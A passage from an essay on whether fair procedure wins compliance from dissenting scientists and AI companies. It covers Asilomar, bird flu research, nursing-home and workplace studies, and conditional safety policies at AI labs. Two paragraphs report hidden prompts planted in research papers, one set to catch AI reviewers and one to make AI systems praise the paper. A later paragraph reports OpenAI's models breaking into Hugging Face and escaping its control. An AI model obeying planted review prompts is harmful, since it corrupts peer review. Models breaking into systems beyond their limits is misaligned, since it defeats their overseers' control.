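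The best-known breach came from a laboratory with no moral objection to the guidelines. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to clone the rat gene for insulin. They used a plasmid that the NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They later said they had confused approval with certification. They destroyed the clones, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published it that June. Nicholas Wade reported the breach in *Science* in September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November. Waiting for certification would have slowed them in the race, and using the plasmid must have seemed harmless, neither of which a better consultation in 1975 would have changed.

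The publicity was dangerous for other biologists because Congress was considering several bills to regulate their work. None passed, but the threat of legislation gave scientists who disliked the guidelines a reason to want their colleagues to follow them.

Laboratory technicians, people living near the laboratories and environmental groups had no real part in the Asilomar decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a secure laboratory, the city council held its own hearings in 1976 and appointed a board of local residents to study the risks. After hearing months of evidence, the board let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Residents who had feared the work thus had a say that they had not had at Asilomar, and the biologists were still able to do nearly everything they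 wanted.

### The bird flu pause

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. A US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

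In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They were dissenters of a sort, because their statement defended the research as important to public health and safely conducted. They said the pause would give governments and the public time to discuss the work. It lasted a year, during which participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing the papers in full, the American board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared.

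The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, in a letter saying that work could resume in countries that had decided under what conditions to allow it. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer, until the US government finished its rules for funding such studies. As with recombinant DNA, the scientists who did the work both called the pause and decided when to end it. Poultry workers and the general public, who would be among the first to suffer from an escaped virus, had no vote on either decision.

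Fear of something worse seems to explain this pause better than deference to a fair process, since there had hardly been a process when it began. Fouchier and Kawaoka both received money from the NIH, and a public fight could have led to much harsher restrictions. Later events support this explanation. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Researchers who objected could argue for exemptions, and some got them, but they could not end that pause themselves, and it lasted until December 2017.

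Fouchier's dispute with his own government is a clearer case of acceptance, because he followed a rule he thought was wrong while fighting it through an agreed channel. Dutch officials told him that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, because the methods could help someone make a weapon. He thought this was an attack on scientific publishing and at first said he would submit the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest and received one, and his institution challenged the requirement in court. But publishing without a licence could have been a crime, so it is impossible to tell how much of his compliance came from respect for the law and how much from a wish to avoid prosecution.

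### What AI researchers object to

AI researchers may dislike a restriction for very different reasons. One may think that a safety test before release is too expensive for a university laboratory. A cheaper test would satisfy her, and a hearing at which officials took her figures seriously might be enough. Another may think it wrong to withhold a model's weights, the learned numbers that let others run and modify it, because secrecy gives a few companies too much power. Making the rule cheaper to follow would not satisfy him. Both might sign the same letter against a bill, so an agency would have to ask them Skitka's questions to tell their objections apart.

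Other researchers think that nobody should be allowed to build the most powerful systems. They object to what SB 53 permits, and the duties it imposes may seem almost irrelevant to them. No law makes them build anything, so they have nothing to comply with, and acceptance for them means not obstructing people whose work the law allows. Members of the group Stop AI did obstruct such work when they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and were arrested.

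Many opponents of building such systems are less absolute. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support. Someone who means this would accept a permission to build if it came about in the right way, so procedure still matters a good deal to them. Rejecting the permission even then would show the kind of conviction that Skitka describes.

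### What they do, and whom they trust

Recent disputes over research rules in AI have mostly been about careers and convenience. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including through a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some staff objected that not publishing would ruin their careers, and some left. Those who stayed could be dismissed for ignoring the rule, so their compliance is poor evidence that they thought it legitimate.

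For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning let reviewers say whether they preferred a policy that banned language models from reviewing or one that allowed limited help. The organisers then hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model include telltale phrases in a review. They rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed to the ban and broken it. These reviewers were hardly dissenters, and they had more say over their rule than almost anyone governed by an AI law. They still broke it when doing so saved time and seemed unlikely to be noticed. Most reviewers under the ban were not caught breaking it, but the hidden instructions would have missed anyone who was careful.

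Some authors have broken the rules and defended doing so. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI systems to review them favourably. One professor involved said the instructions were meant to catch lazy reviewers who used AI even though many conferences forbade it. This may have been an excuse, since the instructions would also have earned the paper a better review.

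Surveys suggest that AI researchers would trust a rule more if it came from scientists. Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that they most trusted scientific and international organisations to manage AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and very little in Facebook and national militaries. A majority also wanted institutions in the field to review papers for possible harms before publication. This support is encouraging for publication norms, but it is easier to favour such a review in a survey than to accept one that stops one's own paper.

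The Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in April 2025, found little trust in the government or in companies, which now write most of the rules. Of these experts, 53 per cent had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, and 55 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. University experts were much more doubtful about companies than experts who worked in them. A careful consultation could raise trust, at least among researchers whose objection is practical. Where the objection is moral, the assisted suicide survey suggests that distrust comes partly from the conviction itself, so a fairer hearing would reduce it less.

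### Who signs a mathematical proof

Mathematicians have recently tried to set a norm for crediting AI, but they have very little means of enforcing it. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

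Some signatories may see human authorship as a matter of right and wrong, and others as a sensible convention about who answers for mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree with them on principle, or may just want credit for what their models can do. In either case, the declaration's supporters have much less influence over the companies than biologists had over one another in 1974, when they relied on each other for grants and plasmids. The companies don't depend on mathematicians for funding or research materials, and they can publish a proof on their own websites if a journal objects to the listed author.

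## Whether firms respond to fair procedure as people do

Nearly all the research so far concerns individuals, such as drivers, students, litigants, and scientists deciding about their own experiments. AI safety rules mostly bind companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A dismissive hearing can insult a company's executives but not the company itself, whose decisions depend on executives, lawyers, boards and investors, most of whom never attend a hearing. A chief executive who thinks the hearing was fair may still have to explain to shareholders why the company is spending money on a rule it could have evaded.

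Companies can also react to unfairness in ways that individuals can't. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the director of an American nursing-home trade association, who predicted that if homes thought a fine was unfair, they would pay it out of the budget for food or medical supplies, and the owners would then blame the bureaucrats for what happened to the patients. An AI company that resented a fine could similarly take the money from its safety team.

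### How fairness could reach a company's conduct

Fair procedure can influence a firm most directly through the executives who decide how seriously to take a rule. This should work best in a small organisation run by one person, because in a larger one other people dilute the executive's opinion. In the earlier arithmetic, complying costs the developer 10 and refusing costs it 6. If its chief executive values the fair process at 5 and only her opinion counts, the company complies. If a board that gives the process no weight has half the say, V falls to 2.5, the total cost of refusing is 8.5, and the company refuses.

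A fair process could also work through the staff who carry out the rule, but only if they know about the process. *Fair Process* (Kim and Mauborgne, 2003) describes a pay deal that Volkswagen made in 1992 with the head of the union at its factory in Puebla, Mexico. The deal gave workers a 20 per cent rise, but the union's leaders had not consulted them or properly explained its changes to work rules. The workers walked out, which cost the company up to $10 million a day. An AI company's head of policy could likewise spend months negotiating a rule and think the process excellent, while the engineers who have to run the tests it requires first read about the rule in the news.

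A company and its regulators deal with each other over many decisions and may come to trust each other. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that compliance in Australian nursing homes improved more where inspectors trusted the industry. However, the inspectors were also more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so they may simply have been good at guessing which homes would improve.

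### Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government took over inspecting nursing homes from the states and introduced 31 standards for areas such as health care, privacy and safety. Makkai and Braithwaite used the new programme for what they describe as the first quantitative test of how procedural justice affects compliance by companies rather than individuals.

Teams of at least two inspectors, including a trained nurse, visited 410 homes for an average of six and a half hours each. They judged whether the home met each standard, then discussed their ratings with the staff and sometimes came back for more information. Each home received a total score from 0 to 31. The scores were unusually reliable, with a reliability between 0.93 and 0.96 when independent inspectors rated 50 of the homes.

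The researchers interviewed the directors of nursing, who ran the homes, sometimes for three hours or more. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit. By then 103 of the homes had a new director. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the directors of the other 238, and 83 per cent replied. It covered most of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. Under "control", the researchers asked whether inspectors had given the directors enough opportunity to put their point of view, whether inspectors had taken notice of it, and whether it had influenced the final ratings. About half of the directors thought their view had influenced the ratings.

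In the main analysis of 192 homes, an overall measure of fairness, on a scale from 0 to 10, did not significantly predict a home's second score after controlling for its first. Each extra point was associated with a gain of 0.15 of a standard, with a standard error of 0.20. This estimate is too imprecise to show that fairness had no effect, since the difference between a director at the bottom of the scale and one at the top could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about two standards to a gain of about five.

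When Makkai and Braithwaite examined the components of fairness separately, only control had a significant effect. Homes improved more when their directors felt they had some control over the process. The researchers had expected control to matter most, partly because they had watched 58 inspections, so the result is less likely to be a fluke than if they had found it by trying each component in turn.

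Praise also helped. Inspectors reported how often they used it, for example by giving a home credit where it was due, and each extra point on the praise scale was associated with a gain of 0.62 of a standard (standard error 0.19). That implies a gain of about one and a half standards for homes whose inspection team praised one standard deviation more than average. The directors' expectations of punishment made no significant difference, although possible sanctions included the loss of all federal funding. An earlier study of the same industry, Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, had found some evidence that homes complied more when their directors thought inspectors would detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered.

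The effect of control has two rival explanations. Directors with more influence may have talked the inspectors into better ratings without improving the care, though Makkai and Braithwaite think the high reliability of the ratings makes this unlikely. The more serious possibility is that the improvement came first. Directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as good listeners. But the directors' satisfaction with the programme correlated only weakly with their latest scores (0.15) and more strongly with how fair they thought the process was (0.54). These directors seem to have been less focused on the result than the Swedes who read about referendums.

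They also had less to be unhappy about. On average, they agreed with the inspectors' ratings on 28.5 of the 31 standards, and 42 per cent agreed on all of them. Few seem to have been in serious conflict with the inspectors, though a director can agree that her home failed a standard and still think the standard foolish. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that other aspects of fairness might matter more where companies are less satisfied with their regulators, as frontier developers may well be.

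They also mention research by Allan Lind and colleagues on companies whose civil suits went to court-ordered arbitration in the United States. Company representatives' views of the arbitration's fairness helped explain whether they accepted the award or went to trial. This comes closer to losers' consent, because rejecting an award is a real decision with real costs. But a company that goes to trial is still using an agreed procedure, so the result is better evidence of how long companies keep fighting than of whether they evade a decision once it is final.

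### Environmental managers

In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked American professionals with environmental responsibilities what they would do in a manager's place. In three scenarios, the manager ignored an order from an environmental agency, ignored the rules for labelling hazardous waste, or released a toxic substance at three times the permitted level. In two others, the manager did more than the law required, by keeping emissions 40 per cent below the limit or by tightening security around toxic chemicals. In all, 717 people took part, about 12 per cent of those contacted, and the researchers analysed 1,465 responses to scenarios.

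Researchers found only limited support for the theory. Managers who thought regulators should let people defend their conduct were slightly more willing to tighten security (a standardised coefficient of 0.095), but no more willing to cut emissions. Those who thought the government should leave people alone unless they had done something blameworthy were less likely to ignore an agency's order. The researchers treat this belief as a measure of impartiality, though it sounds at least as much like a preference for small government.

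Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness matters when a company deals directly with officials. Ignoring an order and improving security both involve contact with an agency, whereas a company can mislabel waste without speaking to anyone. The idea is plausible, but they inferred it from which scenarios showed an effect and did not measure how much contact the managers had with regulators. The scenarios also differ in other ways, and they acknowledge that security against terrorists may appeal to patriotism. The effects may also be partly due to chance. The researchers tested four beliefs about fair procedure in each of five scenarios, and two of the 20 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, when about one would be expected by chance alone.

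The survey's larger weakness is that it measured how much managers valued fairness, not how fairly they had been treated. Managers who care strongly about being heard might comply more after a good hearing and less after a bad one. If the survey included managers with both experiences, the two effects could cancel out, even if fair treatment made a big difference.

One of the questions, whether people should obey a law even if it goes against what they think is right, comes close to the idea of acceptance. Managers who agreed were less likely to ignore an agency's order (a coefficient of −1.184), but not significantly less likely to release toxins or mislabel waste. So managers' willingness to obey laws they disagree with may matter more once officials have told a company exactly what to do. But that willingness doesn't depend on how lawmakers made the rule, so it would apply equally to an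 unfairly made one.

The clearest result is that respondents were more willing both to break the rules and to do more than the rules required when the scenario said that a supervisor had asked the manager to act. The researchers assigned this detail at random, so it probably changed what people said they would do. This suggests that a fair hearing has to persuade executives to accept a rule, because staff who respect the rule may still ignore it if told to.

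### Heads of subsidiaries

The most favourable evidence comes from inside companies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne of the business school INSEAD studied how multinationals get the heads of their foreign subsidiaries to carry out global strategies. These managers resemble dissenting companies in some ways. They run their own organisations, know more about local conditions than head office does, and may have to give up something for a plan they think is mistaken. They told the researchers that incentive pay, monitoring and punishments were easy to dodge.

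MIT Sloan Management Review's *Making Global Strategies Work* sets out five principles that the managers associated with a fair process:

- Head office knows the subsidiary's local situation.
- Communication goes both ways while head office is making the strategy.
- Head office treats its subsidiaries fairly consistently.
- Subsidiaries can legitimately challenge its views and decisions.
- Head office explains its final decisions to them.

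A regulator could follow all five. The first would be the hardest for a small agency, which would have to understand how each developer trains and tests its models.

*Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance* (Kim and Mauborgne, 1993) reports that managers who thought the process was fair complied more with head office's decisions. Kim and Mauborgne collected data from 19 multinationals in two stages, so they could relate managers' opinions of the process to what the managers did afterwards. Part of the effect was direct, and part came through greater commitment, trust and satisfaction with the outcome. The effect was stronger in global industries than in "multidomestic" ones, where companies compete separately in each country, possibly because subsidiaries in a global industry depend more on one another, which makes it harder for head office to tell which of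 them is holding back.

MIT Sloan Management Review distinguishes compulsory execution, which means doing what the job formally requires, from voluntary execution, which means making an effort beyond that. The effect of fair process on voluntary execution did not differ significantly between subsidiary managers who liked the outcome and those who didn't. The effect on compulsory execution did differ, so an average over both groups is a poor guide to how much fair process led disappointed managers to do what their jobs required.

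The result on voluntary effort is encouraging for AI rules that leave the details to companies. Writing a useful safety framework under SB 53, for example, takes effort that the state can't easily compel. If disappointed executives respond as these managers did, a fair process might improve the frameworks even if it didn't change how many companies published one.

Some of the managers' cooperation may have come from better decisions. *A Procedural Justice Model of Strategic Decision Making* reports, from the experience of 63 decision units, that the same five principles help head offices devise effective strategies. The paper concerns the quality of strategies, not compliance, but it complicates the compliance results because a subsidiary that can challenge a bad plan may get a better one that is easier to carry out. In the earlier arithmetic, that lowers C instead of raising V, and the manager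 who complies may no longer disagree with the plan.

*Fair Process* compares two factories owned by an elevator manufacturer it calls Elco. At Chester, which had excellent labour relations, managers brought in consultants and reorganised the work without consulting employees or explaining why. Quality fell, fights broke out, and some employees refused assignments "even if you fire me". At High Park, where a strong union was likely to resist, managers explained why the change was needed and asked employees to help design it, and the expected resistance never came. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two factories, chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, and because Elco reorganised Chester first, so its managers had also learned what could go wrong with the new system by the time they reached High Park.

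Kim and Mauborgne conclude that people will commit even to decisions they disagree with if they think the process was fair. That may be truer of employees than of companies. The head of a subsidiary belongs to the company whose plan she carries out, and her career usually depends on it. She has good reason, under the group-value model, to care whether head office respects her. An AI company in San Francisco has no such tie to the European Commission, and its executives can gain standing with their colleagues by resisting the Commission.

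Trust also affects how much a fair process helps someone who gets a bad outcome. Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos found in five studies that employees who trusted management reacted especially badly when both the outcome and the process were bad, while employees who distrusted management reacted especially well when both were good. This suggests that a fair process softens a bad outcome mainly for people who already trust the decision-maker. In Van den Bos's earlier experiments with Lind, voice mattered less when people already knew whether they could trust the authority, which seems to point the other way. The difference may be that employees have a long history with their managers, and being treated unfairly by someone they trust hurts more than rudeness from a stranger. Large developers also have a history with their regulators, so the employee studies are probably the better guide to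 them.

### How well this fits AI companies

None of these researchers tested whether a company that got a fair hearing on a proposed law was more likely to follow it. The nursing-home directors judged how inspectors applied the 31 standards, not how the government had chosen them. Rorie and colleagues asked mostly about dealings with regulators, and Kim and Mauborgne studied the internal management of private companies. If AI developers respond to fair treatment as nursing homes do, the findings are mainly useful to the officials who will enforce SB 53. Those officials should discuss a framework's faults with the company before they sue, and be willing to change their minds.

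Frontier AI developers also have much more at stake than nursing homes did. A nursing home might have had to retrain some staff or rearrange some rooms to meet a standard it disliked. A limit on training might force a frontier developer to delay a product worth billions, and its investors are unlikely to accept that, however courteous officials are. Fair procedure is more likely to win firms' acceptance of duties that cost little, such as reporting incidents.

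Very few companies develop frontier AI, so researchers can't compare hundreds of them as Makkai and Braithwaite did, but a regulator can get to know every chief executive personally. The large developers already deal with officials often, which should help if Rorie and colleagues are right about direct contact. With so few companies, though, one badly handled case could damage relations with a large part of the industry.

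Those relations may not last, because people in AI change jobs often. Even among the nursing homes, 30 per cent of those inspected twice had a new director in under two years, and any goodwill the old director felt towards the inspectors probably left with her. A developer's new head of policy may know nothing of the hearings that won over her predecessor. For a fair process to have lasting effects, an agency would need to publish its reasons, so that people who weren't there can judge them.

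AI researchers are harder to replace than most employees, and many have strong views about safety, which gives them unusual power over their employers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with very little explanation. The board had the legal right to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had a lot of money at stake as well as a grievance about how the board had behaved, so it is hard to say how much the procedure mattered.

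Employees could use the same power to support a rule. An engineer who thinks California listened to people like her may refuse to help write an empty framework, or may report one to the Attorney General. Her employer would then have more reason to expect the state to find out, and the chance of detection was the only part of deterrence that seemed to influence the nursing homes. A regulator might therefore gain more by consulting a developer's engineers than by meeting privately with its chief executive again.

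## Consent that depends on whether rivals comply

Even if a regulator persuades a developer's chief executive and engineers to accept a rule, the company may still break it because it expects a competitor to do so first. The Australian nursing homes probably lost few residents by meeting a standard that another home ignored. But a frontier developer that spends three months on safety tests while a rival skips them may lose customers, investors and some of its best staff.

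### Soldiers and taxpayers

Margaret Levi studied a similar problem in taxation and military service, where complying is a burden and one person's contribution makes almost no difference. Levi (1998) points out in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* that a citizen who considered only her own interests would never choose to pay for public services, and that no benefit from a war could make up for dying in it. Yet many people pay their taxes and many enlist. Levi explains this by contingent consent, the idea that most citizens of a democracy will usually go along with a burdensome policy if they believe that the government and their fellow citizens are treating them fairly.

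The research on hearings and police stops was only about whether the authority behaved fairly. Levi also considers whether the other people bound by a rule comply with it. She calls tax payment "quasi-voluntary" because most people choose to pay but the state can punish those who don't. The threat of punishment deters evasion and assures people who are willing to pay that others will pay too.

Much of Levi's evidence comes from conscription. The committee for the Skytte Prize, a Swedish award in political science that Levi won, explains that rulers who needed larger armies could no longer rely on mercenaries or on calling men up for short periods. They turned to universal conscription, which needed the cooperation of much of the population. In *Giving and Refusing Consent*, Levi (2009) examines Canada, where the government imposed conscription in 1917 although French speakers opposed it.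 The decision infuriated much of the French Canadian community and deepened its rift with English speakers.

In the Second World War, the Canadian government promised not to send conscripts overseas, then held a plebiscite in 1942 asking voters to release it from the promise. Most voters nationwide agreed, but most in Quebec refused. Every vote counted equally, as Waldron would want. But the government had made the promise mainly to reassure French Canadians, and the plebiscite let other voters release the government from it.

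Distrust may be only part of the explanation. Many French Canadians felt little attachment to Britain, so they would have had less reason to fight in its wars even if they had trusted the government. A historical comparison can't fully separate the effects of distrust from those of weak attachment.

AI companies also differ from conscripts in why they care what others do. A conscript's danger hardly changes if a neighbour dodges the draft, but he may feel that the neighbour is taking advantage of him. A developer loses money when a rival skips its safety tests, whether or not the developer considers this unfair. A company that says it will comply only if its rivals do may therefore be making a purely commercial calculation.

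### Two labs and one rule

Suppose a rule requires two labs to run long safety tests before each release. The table shows what one lab gets, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 4 | 0 |
| Lab defects | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival complies. Complying then brings the lab 4p on average, and defecting brings 3p + 2(1 − p). Complying pays when

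4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

Now suppose the lab thinks the rule-makers acted fairly, and that this adds V = 1 to the value of complying, as in the earlier model of cost, consequences and procedure. The condition becomes

4p + 1 ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3.

A lab that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of complying would defect in the first case and comply in the second, because fair procedure makes up for some of the missing assurance. Fair procedure may also raise p. If each lab saw the other take part in the hearings and come away satisfied, both have more reason to expect compliance from their rival.

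The lab in this example prefers the rule to no rule, since it gets 4 if both labs comply and 2 if neither does. It can still be a dissenter if it wanted a different rule that would have given it 5. A lab that thinks the tests are worthless might get only 1 from mutual compliance. It would then comply when p + V ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to V ≥ 2. This condition doesn't depend on whether the rival complies, so no promise about competitors would persuade this lab to comply.

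Assurance matters again, but does less good, when cheating pays better. Return to the original table and raise the reward for defecting alone from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first lab to release a new model now takes most of the market. The condition is then

4p + V ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2 − V.

Without V, the lab never complies, because p, the probability that the rival complies, would have to exceed 1. With V = 1, the lab complies only if the rival is certain to. With V = 2, it complies whatever the rival does. But a V of 2 is half of what the lab gets when both comply, and the small effects in the Swedish experiments give little reason to expect a V that large.

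A fine of 2 for defecting while the rival complies would bring the reward back down to 3. The threshold would return to 2/3, or to 1/3 with V = 1. So a fair procedure that achieved almost nothing on its own becomes useful once there is a fine. Fairness can replace some assurance that the rival will comply, but enforcement is still needed where the reward for defecting is high.

The more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to be assured that all of them will comply. Suppose complying is worthwhile for a lab only if all four of its rivals comply, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all four comply is then 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, just short of the two-thirds the lab needs in the easier version of the game.

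### Voting for the rule

Giving people a vote on a rule might increase V, p or both. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more direct democracy have less tax evasion. But communities that choose their own rules may already contain more cooperative people. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (*Institutions and Behavior*, 2010) designed an experiment to separate the effect of voting on a rule from the effect of what kind of people vote for it.

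In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a game in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired every student with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate. They earned 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student earned 10 and the defector earned 60. Defecting always earned a student more points, whatever the other did, and cooperation fell from 32 per cent to 7 per cent over ten rounds.

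Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48. Like the fine in the two-lab example, it made cooperating worthwhile for anyone confident enough that the other player would cooperate. The computer randomly chose whether to count a group's votes. If it didn't count them, it randomly chose whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided this.

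The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the first round after the fine came in.

| | Votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82 | 58 |
| Students who voted against it | 41 | 42 |
| All students | 72 | 50 |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting. In groups that adopted the fine by vote, 76 per cent of the students had voted for it, compared with 52 per cent in groups where the computer imposed it. People who vote for a fine tend to cooperate more anyway. Comparing students who voted the same way removes this problem, because only chance determined whether the computer counted their votes.

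Dal Bó and colleagues then broke down the gap in cooperation of about 55 percentage points between groups that voted for the fine and groups that voted against it. The mix of voters accounted for 4 points, the fine itself for 36, and having chosen it democratically for 14. Players can also learn from a vote that others in their group want to cooperate, but they found that this information did not explain the effect of choosing the fine democratically.

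The benefit came entirely from students who had voted for the fine. Those who had voted against it cooperated no more after losing a vote than after the computer imposed the fine. These students are the dissenters, so the result gives little support to the hope that a vote will win dissenters over. However, only 17 students lost a vote and then played under the fine, so the true effect on them could be an increase or decrease of 20 points or more.

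The losers' later behaviour looks more like contingent consent. From the third to the sixth round under the fine, students who had opposed it cooperated about 30 percentage points more if the group had chosen it than if the computer had. The vote had persuaded the winners to cooperate, and Dal Bó and colleagues think the difference arose partly because opponents kept meeting supporters who cooperated. The effect faded over the last four rounds.

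Under the fine, a student could expect to earn more by cooperating only if the other player's chance of cooperating was above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. Even in groups that had voted for the fine, only 72 per cent cooperated in the first round. A student who guessed that figure correctly could have expected to earn about 7 points, or 14 cents, more by defecting. The students who cooperated were either too optimistic about the others or willing to give up a few cents, whereas an AI company would have far more to lose.

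*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed the effect in the Brown data using a different statistical method. But it found no effect in a second experiment, where people did a real task and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. One possible reason is that voting helps mainly by changing what people expect of one another, which matters only if their earnings are linked. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. If that explanation is right, a vote or an open agreement among AI companies would help most with rules that a single rival can undermine.

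### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies have written this kind of condition into their own safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

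Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, blames a "collective action problem" for the change. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

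- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, it will match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can.
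- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The commitments do not cover a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the commitments do not apply, but it does not promise to.

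Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic's staff had never described the original policy as depending on other companies, and that making it conditional was a massive change. The objection seems fair. A company that intends to keep a promise only if its rivals show similar restraint should say so at the start, because others may rely on the promise.

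Anthropic also made the change before it had to, since it says in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In the two-lab game, this is like a lab withdrawing its promise because it expects the other to cheat. The other lab then has less reason to expect compliance, so each lab's pessimism can justify the other's.

Some changes were unrelated to rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one level of its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying the risks did not call for it. A rival trying to estimate p has to consider such changes too. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic's board can approve another after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission.

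OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

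OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that they are all being careful. So when nobody knows what the others are doing, OpenAI's rule still applies but Anthropic's promise does not. OpenAI's last condition also limits a race to the bottom. If two companies had both adopted it, neither could use it to drop its safeguards below the other's, so safeguards could keep falling only if some company had no such rule. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, which makes its promise weaker than it sounds.

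Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow down for a while in the summer of 2026, and it did not make any of its measures conditional on what its rivals did. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, and that new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

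This shows that a leading company can accept some delay without assurance about its rivals. But OpenAI had just lost control of its models, and another break-in could have been very expensive, so the pause may have been in its interest whatever its competitors did. The pause is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would obey a rule it disliked while others ignored it.

### Proposals to slow down together

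In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Their reason was that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know others also saw a possible need to coordinate. In the two-lab game, such a statement can raise p without changing anyone's payoffs.

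In September, Anthropic's chief executive followed with a three-step plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately but said the others needed coordination. Some agreements between companies would also be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

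Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

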